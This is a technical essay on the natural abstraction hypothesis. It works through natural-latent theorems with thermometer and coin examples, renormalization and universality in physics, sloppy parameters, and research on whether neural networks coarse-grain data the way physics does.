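The pair of thermometers shows how translation fails without redundancy. Alice explains the two readings by a hidden fact, whether the box is hot or cold. Bob has a cruder model in which the second thermometer copies the first with an 18% error rate. The two models make identical predictions about the readings, but nothing in Bob's model determines whether the box is hot, and his best guess is wrong 10% of the time. If X₁ and X₂ are instead batches of a hundred readings each, either batch reveals the state of the box with near certainty. Alice's "hot" is then a function of whatever Bob uses to explain the connection between the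 batches, however crude his model is.

Bob may also know much more than Alice. His latent could include the position of every molecule in one chunk of gas, and the theorem would guarantee only that he could calculate Alice's latent, the temperature, from it. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

The result applies to learners without explicit latent variables, provided they predict well enough. Suppose a network compresses X₁ into an internal state and predicts X₂ from that state as accurately as anyone could from X₁. The state then keeps everything in X₁ that helps predict X₂, so it satisfies mediation, and any natural latent between X₁ and X₂ must be a function of it. For ideal predictors, this is the best theoretical support so far for the claim that different learners find the same summaries.

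### The approximate version and a biased coin

Real systems rarely satisfy either condition exactly. Let ε_med be the information in bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one part. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

If both errors are small, Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low uncertainty in this sense may not mean that some function of Bob's latent gives Alice's with high probability, but it does when the latents have discrete values. A standard inequality limits the error rate of the best guess to half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so 0.12 bits means an error rate of at most 6%.

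One example is a coin whose bias (its probability of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy nearly holds, because each batch gives the bias to within about 0.016 if the coin is close to fair. With batches of ten flips, the margin is about 0.16. The first batch could easily have seven heads and the second four, so the two batches don't reliably give similar estimates of the bias.

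In Wentworth and Lorell's calculation, Alice's quantity is the majority result of the first batch of 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about that majority by 0.058 bits on average. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Their theorem then implies that knowing a coin's true bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, a more careful count of the errors lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

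The majority is only a small part of what the batches share, and the bias itself is harder to handle. Direct calculation gives these figures:

| | 10 flips a batch | 1,000 flips a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the estimated bias (nearly fair coin) | ±0.16 | ±0.016 |
| Chance of misjudging whether the coin favours heads | 12% | 1.3% |
| Information the two batches share | 0.8 bits | 3.9 bits |
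| What a second batch adds about the bias | 0.4 bits | 0.5 bits |

The last row measures the failure of redundancy, which is how much a second batch adds to what the first reveals about the bias. This amount does not shrink with more flips, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by about half a bit. But the information the batches share grows, so the failure falls from more than half of the shared information with ten flips to about an eighth with 1,000. A continuous quantity can therefore be "approximately natural" only relative to the amount of information shared. A discrete fact, such as whether the box of thermometers is hot, can come much closer to being exactly natural.

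Whether a variable is redundant also depends on how the data is divided into parts. A die's bias is approximately redundant between the first 500 and the last 500 of 1,000 rolls, but not across the 1,000 individual rolls, because a single roll gives almost no information about it. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into larger parts in this way, which usually gives much better error bounds.

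### A flawed proof and its replacement

The last row of the table uses a weaker form of redundancy, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic. It requires only that the second part adds little information about the latent once an observer has seen the first. The translation theorem requires the stronger, deterministic form, in which one part leaves almost no uncertainty about the latent. The exact bias of a coin can't meet this requirement, because no finite number of flips reveals its hundredth decimal place.

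In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one, which is the stronger kind, exists too, with an error at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's error. This would have been useful in practice, since stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in datasets. But Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report that the proof fails because one step could increase the error without limit. The translation theorem does not depend on this result.

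Harwood and Gillen still believed the statement. In their numerical searches over small distributions, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell proved the statement for two observables with finitely many values. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified the result. Lorell's proof bounds the error ratio at 1,771. Others have since lowered the bound to 96 and proved versions for any number of observables.

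A multiple of 96 is still too large for most purposes. With 1,000 flips a batch, the exact bias of the coin has a total stochastic error of about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with at most 96 bits of error. The batches share only 3.9 bits, so even a constant, which conveys nothing, has a smaller error than that. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth gives a total error of only about 1.5 bits: 0.9 because the batches remain slightly dependent, and 0.3 for each batch because it does not fully determine the rounded value. If the true multiple is close to 2, as the searches suggest, the theorem would give a useful bound in cases like this one.

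### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent between two parts exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both, and the parts are independent given that value. If the parts are already independent, a constant counts as such a quantity. Such quantities can also arise in a system with a slow component and a fast one. Stirring a cup of coffee for a minute removes the original swirls of milk but doesn't change the amount of milk. The amount of milk is then an approximate natural latent between the early and late states, much as the Telephone Theorem would suggest.

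Many systems have no natural latent. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let X₃ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so only a constant can be computed from each bit alone. A constant does not satisfy mediation, because any two bits together determine the third.

The example has no short summary either. If a latent left one bit uncertain, at least one other bit would have to change with it, so the bits would not be independent given the latent. Any latent that satisfies mediation must therefore specify all three bits. Alice and Bob could still translate between their models, but only because each would have to store all three bits. The example counts against the claim that short summaries always exist, but it does not show whether learners agree on them when they do.

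### The choice of variables

Whether these three bits have an exact natural latent depends on how they are grouped. If one part is X₁ and the other is the pair (X₂,X₃), then X₁ is an exact natural latent, because it is the first part and can be computed from the second as the exclusive-or of X₂ and X₃.

Chan, Lang and Jenner raise the same difficulty with a physical example. Two particles are either both on the right or both on the left. To make this precise, suppose they are both near +10 or both near −10, with equal chance, and each strays from there by an independent, normally distributed error of size 1. For all practical purposes, either position reveals the side, and the positions are independent given the side, so the side is a natural latent. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and separation. The separation depends only on the difference between the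 two errors, which is independent of their sum because the errors are normal and of equal size. The centre of mass and the separation therefore share no information, and the side is no longer a natural latent.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some variables over others. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to divide the world into small patches of space and time, but not to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches. An agent's senses do not mix them that way either. The theorems don't depend on how one describes the inside of each patch.

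The critics were only partly persuaded. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it is reasonable physics, but it mixes distant particles. A long series of overlapping local changes can also add up to a global one. Wentworth's reply works fairly well for eyes and cameras, which receive the world already divided into patches. The preferred variables are less clear for a learner whose data are prices or legal documents.

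A related complaint was that the mathematics defined all the redundant information without dividing it into separate concepts. *Condensation* introduces a theory by Sam Eisenstat that makes some progress on this problem. It allows a different latent for each group of observables. In a model of room temperatures across a city, for example, the weather would affect every room and a thermostat setting would affect the rooms of one house. The theory favours models in which, for every group, the latents that affect the group contain nearly the same amount of information as the group itself.

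If two models both do this perfectly, each latent in one is determined by the corresponding latent in the other together with the latents for larger groups. Alice might store how warm a house is, while Bob stores how much warmer it is than the weather would suggest, so Bob also needs the weather to recover Alice's number. Later work showed that any approximate natural latent yields an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. But this theory also starts from a given list of observables.

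### Agreement, encoding and selection

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the two parts in question, though they can disagree about everything else. This is still a demanding assumption. The error bound covers small failures of mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that small disagreements about the predictions can sometimes break the result. They say that a version based on the lengths of computer programs avoids this problem. The assumption would also fail for any subject that an AI system predicts much better than people do, which is where people would most want a translation.

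Even with perfect agreement, the function that takes Bob's latent to Alice's may be infeasible to compute. If Bob scrambles his latent with a one-way permutation, Alice's is still a function of it, and the theorem holds. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism in 2023 and said that encoding had become the main thing he was working on. The 2025 theorem guarantees translation only in principle, so it supports the claim that learners find the same information but not the claim that they encode it similarly.

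These theorems also do not show that training or evolution produces learners that use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect it. A natural latent contains the least information that can account for the connection between two parts, so it suits a predictor with limited internal capacity. It also contains the most information that every part reveals, so it suits a learner that must cope with losing some of its inputs. These reasons are plausible but are not proofs. A large network might have capacity to spare, and could hold a natural latent only implicitly, mixed in with other information. A reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* argued that the programme needs to engage with learning theory, which studies how much data and computation it takes to learn something. A natural latent could exist but take more data or computation to find than any realistic learner has.

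## What coarse-graining in physics shows

According to the Telephone Theorem, only conserved information survives over long distances, but the theorem does not identify the quantities that carry it in a particular system. For some systems, physicists can calculate them. Their method is the renormalization group, which means coarse-graining a system repeatedly and tracking how its description changes. (Coarse-graining is replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, for example by averaging over blocks.)

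One round of the method has three steps:

1. Group neighbouring variables into blocks, and replace each block with a single variable.
2. Work out how the new variables interact, by adding up the probabilities of all the detailed states that fit each coarse one.
3. Rescale the picture so that the blocks are as far apart as the original variables were.

Physicists then repeat the round on the new description. The couplings, the numbers that set the strength of the interactions, usually change each time. The path they trace is called the flow, and a description that a round leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard classification of small departures from a fixed point. Relevant departures grow from round to round, irrelevant ones shrink, and marginal ones stay about the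 same. These terms are technical, and an "irrelevant" quantity may still be important for some purposes.

### A chain of spins

The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet in which each spin points up (+1) or down (−1). In the one-dimensional version, the spins form a row, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(K·Σsᵢsᵢ₊₁). The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to point the same way, and is larger at lower temperatures. At K = 1, neighbours match 88% of the time.

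The simplest way to coarse-grain the chain is to remove every second spin. To remove a spin, a physicist adds up the weights for its two possible values. If the spins on either side of it match, the total is exp(2K) + exp(−2K). If they differ, the total is 2. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, with a new coupling K′ that satisfies

tanh K′ = tanh² K

In the formula, tanh K is the correlation between neighbours. The new neighbours used to be two sites apart, so their correlation is the square of the correlation between the old neighbours.

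If K starts at 1, it falls to about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. After three rounds, neighbours are spins that were eight sites apart, and they match only 56% of the time. Any finite K flows towards the fixed point K = 0, where the spins are independent, and away from the other fixed point at infinite K, where all the spins are aligned. The chain therefore has no long-range order at any temperature above absolute zero. As in the Telephone game, errors accumulate along the chain. At K = 1 the error rate is 12% per step, so information about a spin's direction fades towards zero with distance.

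In two dimensions, removing spins creates new couplings between more distant spins, so physicists have to track many couplings. There is also a critical temperature, above which the flow leads to independent spins and below which it leads to complete alignment. Exactly at that temperature, the flow leads to a third fixed point, where patches of aligned spins come in all sizes.

The only relevant departures from this third fixed point are a temperature slightly above or below the critical one and an outside magnetic field. Each halving of the picture's width doubles the temperature departure, so a magnet that starts 1% too hot is effectively about 64% too hot after six rounds. Over the same rounds, an irrelevant quantity that halved each time would fall to less than 2% of its original size.

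### Why sums look normal

The same method explains why so many quantities follow the normal curve. We start with independent copies of a random variable with mean zero. In each round, we add them in pairs and divide each sum by √2. This preserves the variance, divides the skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) by √2, and halves the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal curve). By the time n variables have been summed, the skewness has shrunk by a factor of √n and the excess kurtosis by a factor of n. Both are zero for the normal distribution, which is a fixed point of this procedure.

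Exponential variables, such as the waiting times between radioactive decays, are very lopsided. Uniform variables are symmetrical and have no tails at all. Their sums nevertheless approach the same curve:

| Variables summed | Exponential: skewness | Exponential: excess kurtosis | Uniform: excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.075 |
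| 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Skewness and excess kurtosis are irrelevant quantities here, and the variance is marginal. The mean is relevant because each round multiplies it by √2, so it grows unless it is exactly zero.

Sums of independent Cauchy variables never approach the normal curve, however they are rescaled, because the variables have infinite variance. The average of two Cauchy variables has exactly the same distribution as each one, so the Cauchy distribution is a fixed point when the sum of two variables is divided by 2 instead of √2. The limiting distribution therefore depends partly on the starting distribution, although a huge range of starting distributions leads to each fixed point.

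### Universality classes

Systems whose flows lead to the same fixed point make up a universality class. The fluids and magnets that follow the same power laws belong to one such class. The magnets are uniaxial, which means that their atomic magnets can point only up or down along one axis. The power laws describe how various properties depend on the temperature gap, which is the distance from the critical temperature, and their exponents are the same for both:

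| In a fluid | In a magnet | Exponent | If the temperature gap shrinks tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density difference between liquid and vapour | Magnetization | 0.326 | Falls by a factor of 2.1 |
| Compressibility | Response to a weak magnetic field | 1.24 | Rises by a factor of 17 |
| Size of the largest typical fluctuations | Size of the largest typical aligned patches | 0.630 | Rises by a factor of 4.3 |

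The exponents come from how fast the relevant quantities grow near the shared fixed point. In three dimensions, each halving of the picture's width roughly triples the temperature gap, which gives the exponent 0.630 because 2 to the power 1/0.630 is about 3. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) notes that the Ising model's statistics also describe liquid mixtures near the temperature where they separate.

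Coarse-graining removes details such as the shapes of the molecules, the exact form of the short-range forces and the arrangement of atoms in the magnet's crystal. The number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered still matter. In a two-dimensional Ising magnet, for example, the magnetization exponent is 1/8. Magnets whose spins can point in any direction belong to another class, with a size exponent of about 0.71.

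Unlike the exponents, the critical temperature is not universal. It depends on molecular details, and is about 290 kelvin for xenon and 647 kelvin for water. The flow discards some information that engineers need for practical work such as designing a steam boiler.

### Choosing the blocks by information

These calculations depend on a good choice of block variable. For the Ising model, physicists usually use the majority value of the four spins in a two-by-two block. In other systems the right choice is far from obvious, so the results may depend heavily on a physicist's insight. *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) replaces this insight with a general rule, which selects the block summary that has the most mutual information with distant parts of the system. The rule ignores a buffer zone around the block so that purely local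 patterns don't count.

They trained a small neural network to follow this rule, using sample configurations and no other knowledge of the physics. When the network had to summarize four Ising spins with one variable, it weighted all four equally, which amounts to the physicists' vote. Repeating the procedure on a 128-by-128 grid located the critical temperature to within 1% and gave a size exponent of 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact two-dimensional value of 1.

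A harder test used dimers, which are like dominoes that cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one. The correct large-scale variables are patterns in the dimers' arrangement, rather than the dimers themselves. These patterns behave like electric fields, and the network found them. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that were tightly linked to each other but to nothing else. The pairs formed an obvious regular pattern, but the network ignored them because they carried no information about distant regions.

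Networks of the same general type, trained in the usual way to reproduce the data's probabilities, picked out completely different patterns from the dimer data. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that different learners find the same summaries. The network that found the physicists' variables did so because its objective was to keep long-range information. A learner with another objective can keep different information, even if it has the same data and a small internal capacity.

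Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, proved a more general connection. They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data V into a summary H while keeping information about a chosen target E. The best summary minimizes

I(V;H) − β·I(H;E)

The first term penalizes storing information about V, and β sets the weight given to each bit of information about the target. When β is small, the best summary stores nothing. Once β passes a threshold, the best summary contains information about one feature, and it adds others at higher thresholds.

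In their proof, V is a region of a system at its critical point and E is everything beyond a wide buffer. The first feature that the best summary tracks is the most relevant quantity in the renormalization sense, which for the two-dimensional Ising model is the magnetization. Gordon and colleagues checked this prediction numerically on a cylinder only three sites around, and the results matched it closely.

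The standard theory of that model explains why compression favors magnetization over local energy. On a large cylinder, across a buffer as long as the cylinder's circumference, the signal from fluctuations in magnetization falls to about 46%, while the signal from fluctuations in local energy falls to about 0.2%. At a great distance, a summary that mixed the two would waste most of the capacity it used for energy. This gives some support to the claim that natural abstractions are discrete, because features enter the summary one at a time and compression removes mixtures. However, the proof covers an ideal compressor whose target is the distant environment, and Gordon and colleagues say that relevant features are "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand".

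### Stiff and sloppy parameters

Machta and colleagues studied which facts about a system's underlying rules, rather than its state, survive coarse-graining. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily an observer could detect a small change in a model's parameters from its behaviour. A combination of parameters is stiff if a small change in it alters the behaviour noticeably, and sloppy if even a large change makes little difference.

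One of their models is a particle that hops along a row of sites. Seven parameters give its chances of moving up to three sites left or right, or of staying put. An observer who looks after a single hop can measure all seven equally well. After several hops, some combinations of the parameters are easier to measure than others. The easiest are those that set the rate at which particles appear or vanish, the average drift and the rate of spreading. The remaining combinations, which affect skewness, kurtosis and finer details of the distribution's shape, become harder to measure with every hop.

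Two hopping rules show how large the effect is. Under the first, the particle always moves one site, left or right with equal chance. Under the second, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites, again left or right with equal chance. Both rules have zero drift and the same variance per hop. After one hop, a single observation can tell them apart. After 100 hops, the chance of being back at the start is 7.96% under the first rule and 7.99% under the second, and it would take roughly 160,000 independent particles to favour the correct rule by 20 to 1.

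Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in an Ising model with 13 parameters on a 64-by-64 grid at its critical temperature. As the observer sees fewer of the spins, two combinations of parameters stay easy to measure. They are the departure from the critical temperature and the external magnetic field, the two relevant quantities from the flow. Models in other fields, including one of signalling inside cells, have similar hierarchies, in which the sloppiest combinations can take about ten billion times as much data to measure as the stiffest.

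This helps explain why short predictive summaries exist outside physics, including in subjects where nobody knows how to do a renormalization calculation. It also leaves learners room to disagree, because they only need to agree about the stiff combinations of parameters to make good large-scale predictions. Two learners could predict a particle's long-run spread equally well while one believes it moves in single steps and the other believes it moves in double jumps.

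The hierarchy also depends on what the observer measures. Neither the hopping model nor the Ising model is sloppy when the observer sees every microscopic detail, and experiments that isolate one parameter at a time need not produce a hierarchy. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) makes the more general point that without observations, there is no natural measure of distance between two settings of a model's parameters.

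### From shared behaviour to shared concepts

Universality describes physical systems, not learners. It therefore supports the convergence claim only for learners that need to know the large-scale behaviour, can observe it, and are constrained enough to discard other details. Many learners probably meet these conditions for temperature or pressure, but the physics does not determine how they encode the information.

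Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tried to measure the two kinds of compression separately inside a learner. They trained a small layer of ten values on top of a fixed random network of 500 units to predict chaotic motion. They repeated this for 100 settings of the fixed network's basic parameters, such as the strength of its inputs. They then scored how little one could tell about those settings from how well the trained layer summarized the true motion, compared with what one could tell from the fixed network's activity. A score of 1 would mean that the quality of the layer's summary revealed nothing detectable about the settings.

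The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, and half of that rise came in the first 8 passes through the data. The layer's ability to predict its own future, beyond what individual units could predict, began its main rise later and was halfway there at about pass 40. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the training targets in time, leaving no temporal structure to learn, the score still rose to about 0.85. Some of the similarity between trained networks can therefore arise without the networks learning how the world behaves. The score also compares only how much each layer's activity reveals about the true motion, so two layers could reveal equal amounts while tracking different parts of it.

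Universality classes are also poor candidates for everyday concepts. People distinguish "fluid" from "magnet" by properties that disappear in the flow to their shared fixed point. The class that contains both is an excellent scientific concept and is evidence that people can learn a natural category, but physicists recognized it only in the twentieth century, so it is hardly evidence that people already use it.

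Universality is sharpest at a critical point, and most familiar objects are far from one. In such objects, fluctuations stay small, and repeated coarse-graining usually leads to a simple description, such as independent blocks that differ only in their averages. This explains well why density is a useful summary of a piece of wood, but it doesn't explain the concept of a tree, whose parts differ systematically and whose shape depends on a long history of growth. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that many sciences lack the clear gap between small and large scales that makes systematic coarse-graining possible.

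### Singular limits

A further philosophical objection is that descriptions at different scales may not fit together at all. It rests on singular limits, where the situation at the limit differs in kind from the situations leading up to it. For example, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 with ε = 0.01 has one solution near 0.99 and another near −101. As ε shrinks to 0, the first approaches 1 and the second goes to minus infinity. At ε = 0 the equation becomes x − 1 = 0, which has only one solution, so someone who started with this simplified equation would have no reason to suspect a second.

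The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that many limits connecting physical theories are like this. Ray optics is the limit of wave optics for very short wavelengths. It correctly predicts where sunlight leaving raindrops concentrates to form a rainbow, but it predicts infinite brightness there. A real rainbow has finite brightness and faint extra bands beside the main bow. Physicists need wave optics to explain the bands, but the bands' positions follow the geometry of the rays, so they use concepts from both theories.

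If the limits between theories are generally singular, physics may be a patchwork in which each scale has its own concepts. A learner with data from one scale might develop concepts that do not turn smoothly into those of a learner at another scale. Combining data from both scales might only produce a larger patchwork instead of a single representation.

This is a good argument against the strong reading of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts one unified set of concepts for all of reality. It is much weaker against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which can allow a different short summary at each scale. Two learners who both study rainbows with good instruments should still agree about the extra bands. Renormalization also deals with a singular limit, because only an infinitely large magnet has a perfectly sharp phase transition. Its results about that limit are among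 the best examples of systems that behave alike despite different details.

### Whether the summary depends on the observer

A related objection is that physics does not dictate the coarse-graining, so somebody has to choose it. The usual example is entropy, which depends on the number of microscopic states that look the same at large scale. Positions and velocities are continuous, so a physicist must divide the possibilities into cells before counting states, and classical mechanics does not fix the cells' size. This version of the objection is not very damaging, because halving the volume of every cell doubles every count, which adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the differences between entropies unchanged.

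The choice of variables matters much more. In an Ising chain with K = −1, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. Removing every second spin squares the correlation between neighbours, which makes it positive, and the new coupling is about 0.66. A chain with K = 1, whose neighbours tend to match, ends up with the same coupling, so one round of coarse-graining erases the difference between the two chains. In two dimensions, averaging over two-by-two blocks can hide a perfect checkerboard, since every block averages to zero. A block variable that gives alternate sites opposite signs before averaging would preserve the pattern.

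Different ways of combining the same data can also lead to different fixed points. Frank and Smith (2010), in *A simple derivation and classification of common probability distributions*, distinguish adding measurements from recording their extremes, which lead to two separate families of distributions. Suppose one engineer tracks the total of many independent loads on a bridge and another tracks the largest. The distribution of the total approaches a normal shape whether the loads are exponentially or uniformly distributed. But the distribution of the largest load has a long tail towards high values if the loads are exponential, and piles up just below the maximum possible load if they are uniform.

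Greenspan and colleagues point out that, in physical systems, many coarse-graining schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, and that physicists have considerable freedom in practice to choose among them. Rules based on mutual information make the choice even less arbitrary. Once someone has specified the region and what counts as far away, the system's statistics determine the variables, including an alternating pattern if that pattern carries information over long distances. Someone still has to choose what the variables should predict, but choosing distant regions depends much less on personal judgment than hand-picking the variables.

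In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell reply that a gas's conserved quantities are the best summary of it for any observer. Wentworth calls this a fact about the gas's dynamics in *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*. The reply is a good answer to the idea that an observer could simply prefer other summaries, because observers can't choose what the collisions conserve.

But the list of conserved quantities can depend on the timescale the observer cares about. Hydrogen and oxygen can sit mixed at room temperature for years without noticeably reacting, so the amount of each gas belongs in the summary. After a spark they burn to form water, and only the numbers of hydrogen and oxygen atoms stay fixed. Two observers who care about different timescales can therefore need different summaries, although each could understand the other's.

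*The conversation*, a published exchange between Wentworth and another researcher, tests the reply with an observer who cares only about one particle's position. Wentworth answers that pressure, volume and temperature are still the best available summary, because chaos makes the particle's later position unpredictable beyond what they reveal. Wentworth says "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track", because an observer's measurements limit which large-scale states it can distinguish. The other researcher concludes that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, and Wentworth agrees.

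Wentworth's case for convergence here depends more on general intelligence than on physics. An agent that does not know what it will need has reason to learn many abstractions and to pick up new ones when they become useful. People cannot see infrared light, for example, but they have built thermal cameras and now reason about heat patterns quite easily. Capable learners could therefore plausibly acquire each other's concepts, but the argument does not establish how much their concepts overlap before they have a reason to build the same instruments.

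## Whether neural networks coarse-grain as physics does

The physics of universality would bear directly on the convergence claim if learning were a kind of renormalization. A network's architecture and random initial weights would then be like the shapes of molecules, details that matter at first but later stop mattering. Several groups of physicists have looked for something like renormalization in learning.

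### Boltzmann machines and block spins

The best-known early attempt was Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014). It studied restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a layer of visible on/off units that hold the data and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect. The connection weights determine an energy E(v,h) for each joint configuration of visible units v and hidden units h, and the configuration's probability is proportional to exp(−E). Training adjusts the weights until the visible units, taken alone, have nearly the same distribution as the data. To make a deep network, engineers stack the machines so that the hidden units of one supply the data for the next.

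The physicist Leo Kadanoff's variational form of the renormalization group has similar ingredients. It adds a smaller set of coarse spins h to the original spins v, couples the two sets through an adjustable function T(v,h), and sums over the original spins to find how the coarse ones interact. If H(v) is the energy of the original spins, Mehta and Schwab's mapping is

T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h)

With this substitution, the machine's hidden units have the same distribution as Kadanoff's coarse spins. His procedure is exact when the sum of exp T(v,h) over all h equals 1 for every v, which happens when the machine reproduces the data perfectly.

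Mehta and Schwab's algebra is correct, but it proves less than their paper's title suggests, because a procedure can satisfy their equations without being renormalization. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) gives a counterexample. It keeps the distribution of the visible spins and that of the hidden spins, but makes the two sets independent of each other. The equations still hold, although the hidden spins now contain no information about the visible ones.

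Mehta and Schwab trained a neural network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on snapshots of the two-dimensional Ising model just above its critical temperature. The network had no built-in information about which spins were neighbours, yet each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the grid, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as in block-spin coarse-graining. A penalty during training pushed weights towards zero, which limits how many spins a unit uses but does not favour neighbours. The patches probably formed because nearby spins are the most strongly correlated in the data.

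De Mello Koch and his co-authors found a closer match at large scales than at small ones. They passed configurations back and forth through a trained machine and measured how correlations in the results fell with distance. For the spins, the rate was close to the exact critical value. For the local energy, the estimates never settled on a value, although genuine Ising data on a 10-by-10 grid gave an exponent of 1.02 against the exact value of 1. The machine had captured the spin, the more relevant of the model's two relevant quantities, but missed the local energy, through which a departure from the critical temperature acts.

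### Relevance depends on the task

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected to comparing renormalization with unsupervised learning, in which a network looks for patterns without a stated target. They argued that renormalization makes sense only after someone has specified which features matter. For example, a liquid's temperature is nearly sufficient to predict whether it will burn a person's finger. Without a target like this, there is no reason to choose temperature over the position of one molecule.

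In their toy model of images, three weights control the brightness of the pixels, how steeply the brightness changes, and how sharply it curves. The full model has further weights for finer detail. Averaging over blocks b pixels wide multiplies these three weights by b², 1 and 1/b² respectively, so with blocks eight pixels wide, the curvature weight shrinks to 1/64 of its original value. After this averaging, a program can still distinguish images by their overall brightness, but it loses most of the information it needs to distinguish images that differ only in the curvature weight.

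Koch-Janusz and Ringel's dimer experiment supports this objection, because the training objective determined which patterns a network kept. But Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick left open the possibility that machine learning might have its own version of renormalization, in which some other transformation replaces the change of scale.

### Broader data and the Hierarchical Feature Model

Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, propose such a transformation, in which training on a broader range of data serves as the physicists' rescaling step. Suppose a learner trained on Earth's animals must now cover animals from many planets, with no extra capacity. To make room for new broad distinctions, it has to give up fine ones, such as the difference between whales and dolphins.

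Their theory describes a layer by n on/off features, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed, and by the probability of each combination. Broadening the data changes the probabilities in three steps:

1. Add a new broadest feature that is on half the time, independently of all the others.
2. With probability r, switch every feature off. The value of r is chosen to keep the layer's entropy constant.
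3. Drop the most detailed feature.

Repeating these steps leads to a unique fixed point for each level of entropy. This fixed point matches the n broadest features of a Hierarchical Feature Model with infinitely many features. That model gives each combination a probability proportional to exp(−g·m), where g is a constant and m is the position of the most detailed feature that is on. With three features, for example, the combinations 001, 011, 101 and 111 are equally likely, because the third feature is on in all of them. If r is 0.2, each further level of detail makes a combination 0.4 times as likely. The model is an exponential family whose only sufficient statistic is m.

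The starting point does not matter because, after n rounds with r fixed, every original feature has either dropped off the end of the list or been switched off. Convergence therefore follows from the definition of the transformation. It is still an open question whether training on broader data resembles this transformation, which assumes that each new broad feature is independent of everything already known. That is a strong assumption, since animals on a newly discovered continent, for example, mostly have familiar body plans.

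Orientale Caputo and colleagues tested the theory on deep belief networks, which are stacks of Boltzmann machines, and on autoencoders, which compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The belief networks had ten hidden layers, and the autoencoders in the main tests had 12 units in the narrow layer. The researchers first trained the networks on handwritten digits, then added letters and pictures of clothing, and for some belief networks photographs as well. For each layer, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the theoretical distribution, which is zero for a perfect match.

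The match was partial. In the belief networks, the divergence generally fell as depth and breadth increased together. But at a fixed depth, layers first moved towards the model as the data became broader, then away from it. This fits the theory's prediction that broader data needs more depth, but it could also mean that small networks were running out of capacity. The order in which the researchers added the datasets also affected the results. When they trained ten times longer than in the main runs, the representations collapsed onto one or two states.

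The autoencoders followed the prediction more closely, approaching the theoretical distribution as depth and breadth increased. In a network with six hidden layers trained on the letters and clothing, the ten most common states were also the theory's ten most probable. The theory does not specify which unit should count as the broadest feature, so the researchers searched for the best-fitting order of units and also fitted g. Twelve units have about 479 million possible orders, so some of the agreement could come from this fitting.

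Even a perfect match with the model would not show what a network's features mean. The model describes how often combinations of features occur, and Orientale Caputo and colleagues stress that it contains no information about what the data are about. That information is in the weights that turn a combination into an image. The researchers compare this with file compression, which turns very different data into similar-looking random strings. Similarly, a network trained on animals and another trained on contracts could both fit the model perfectly.

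### Universality in learning curves

In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) apply renormalization to a network's outputs instead of its layers. They start with infinitely wide networks, for which the theory is simple because random variation in the weights produces a Gaussian distribution of outputs. They split the function a network learns into modes, which are patterns across the inputs, ranked by how easily the network learns them. The strength λₖ of mode k falls as a power of k, as it does for many real datasets.

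With P training examples and a noise level κ, the network on average reproduces a fraction λₖ/(λₖ + κ/P) of mode k. It learns strong modes almost completely and weak ones hardly at all. If λₖ falls as k^(−1.2), the network can learn about 6.8 times as many modes from ten times as much data.

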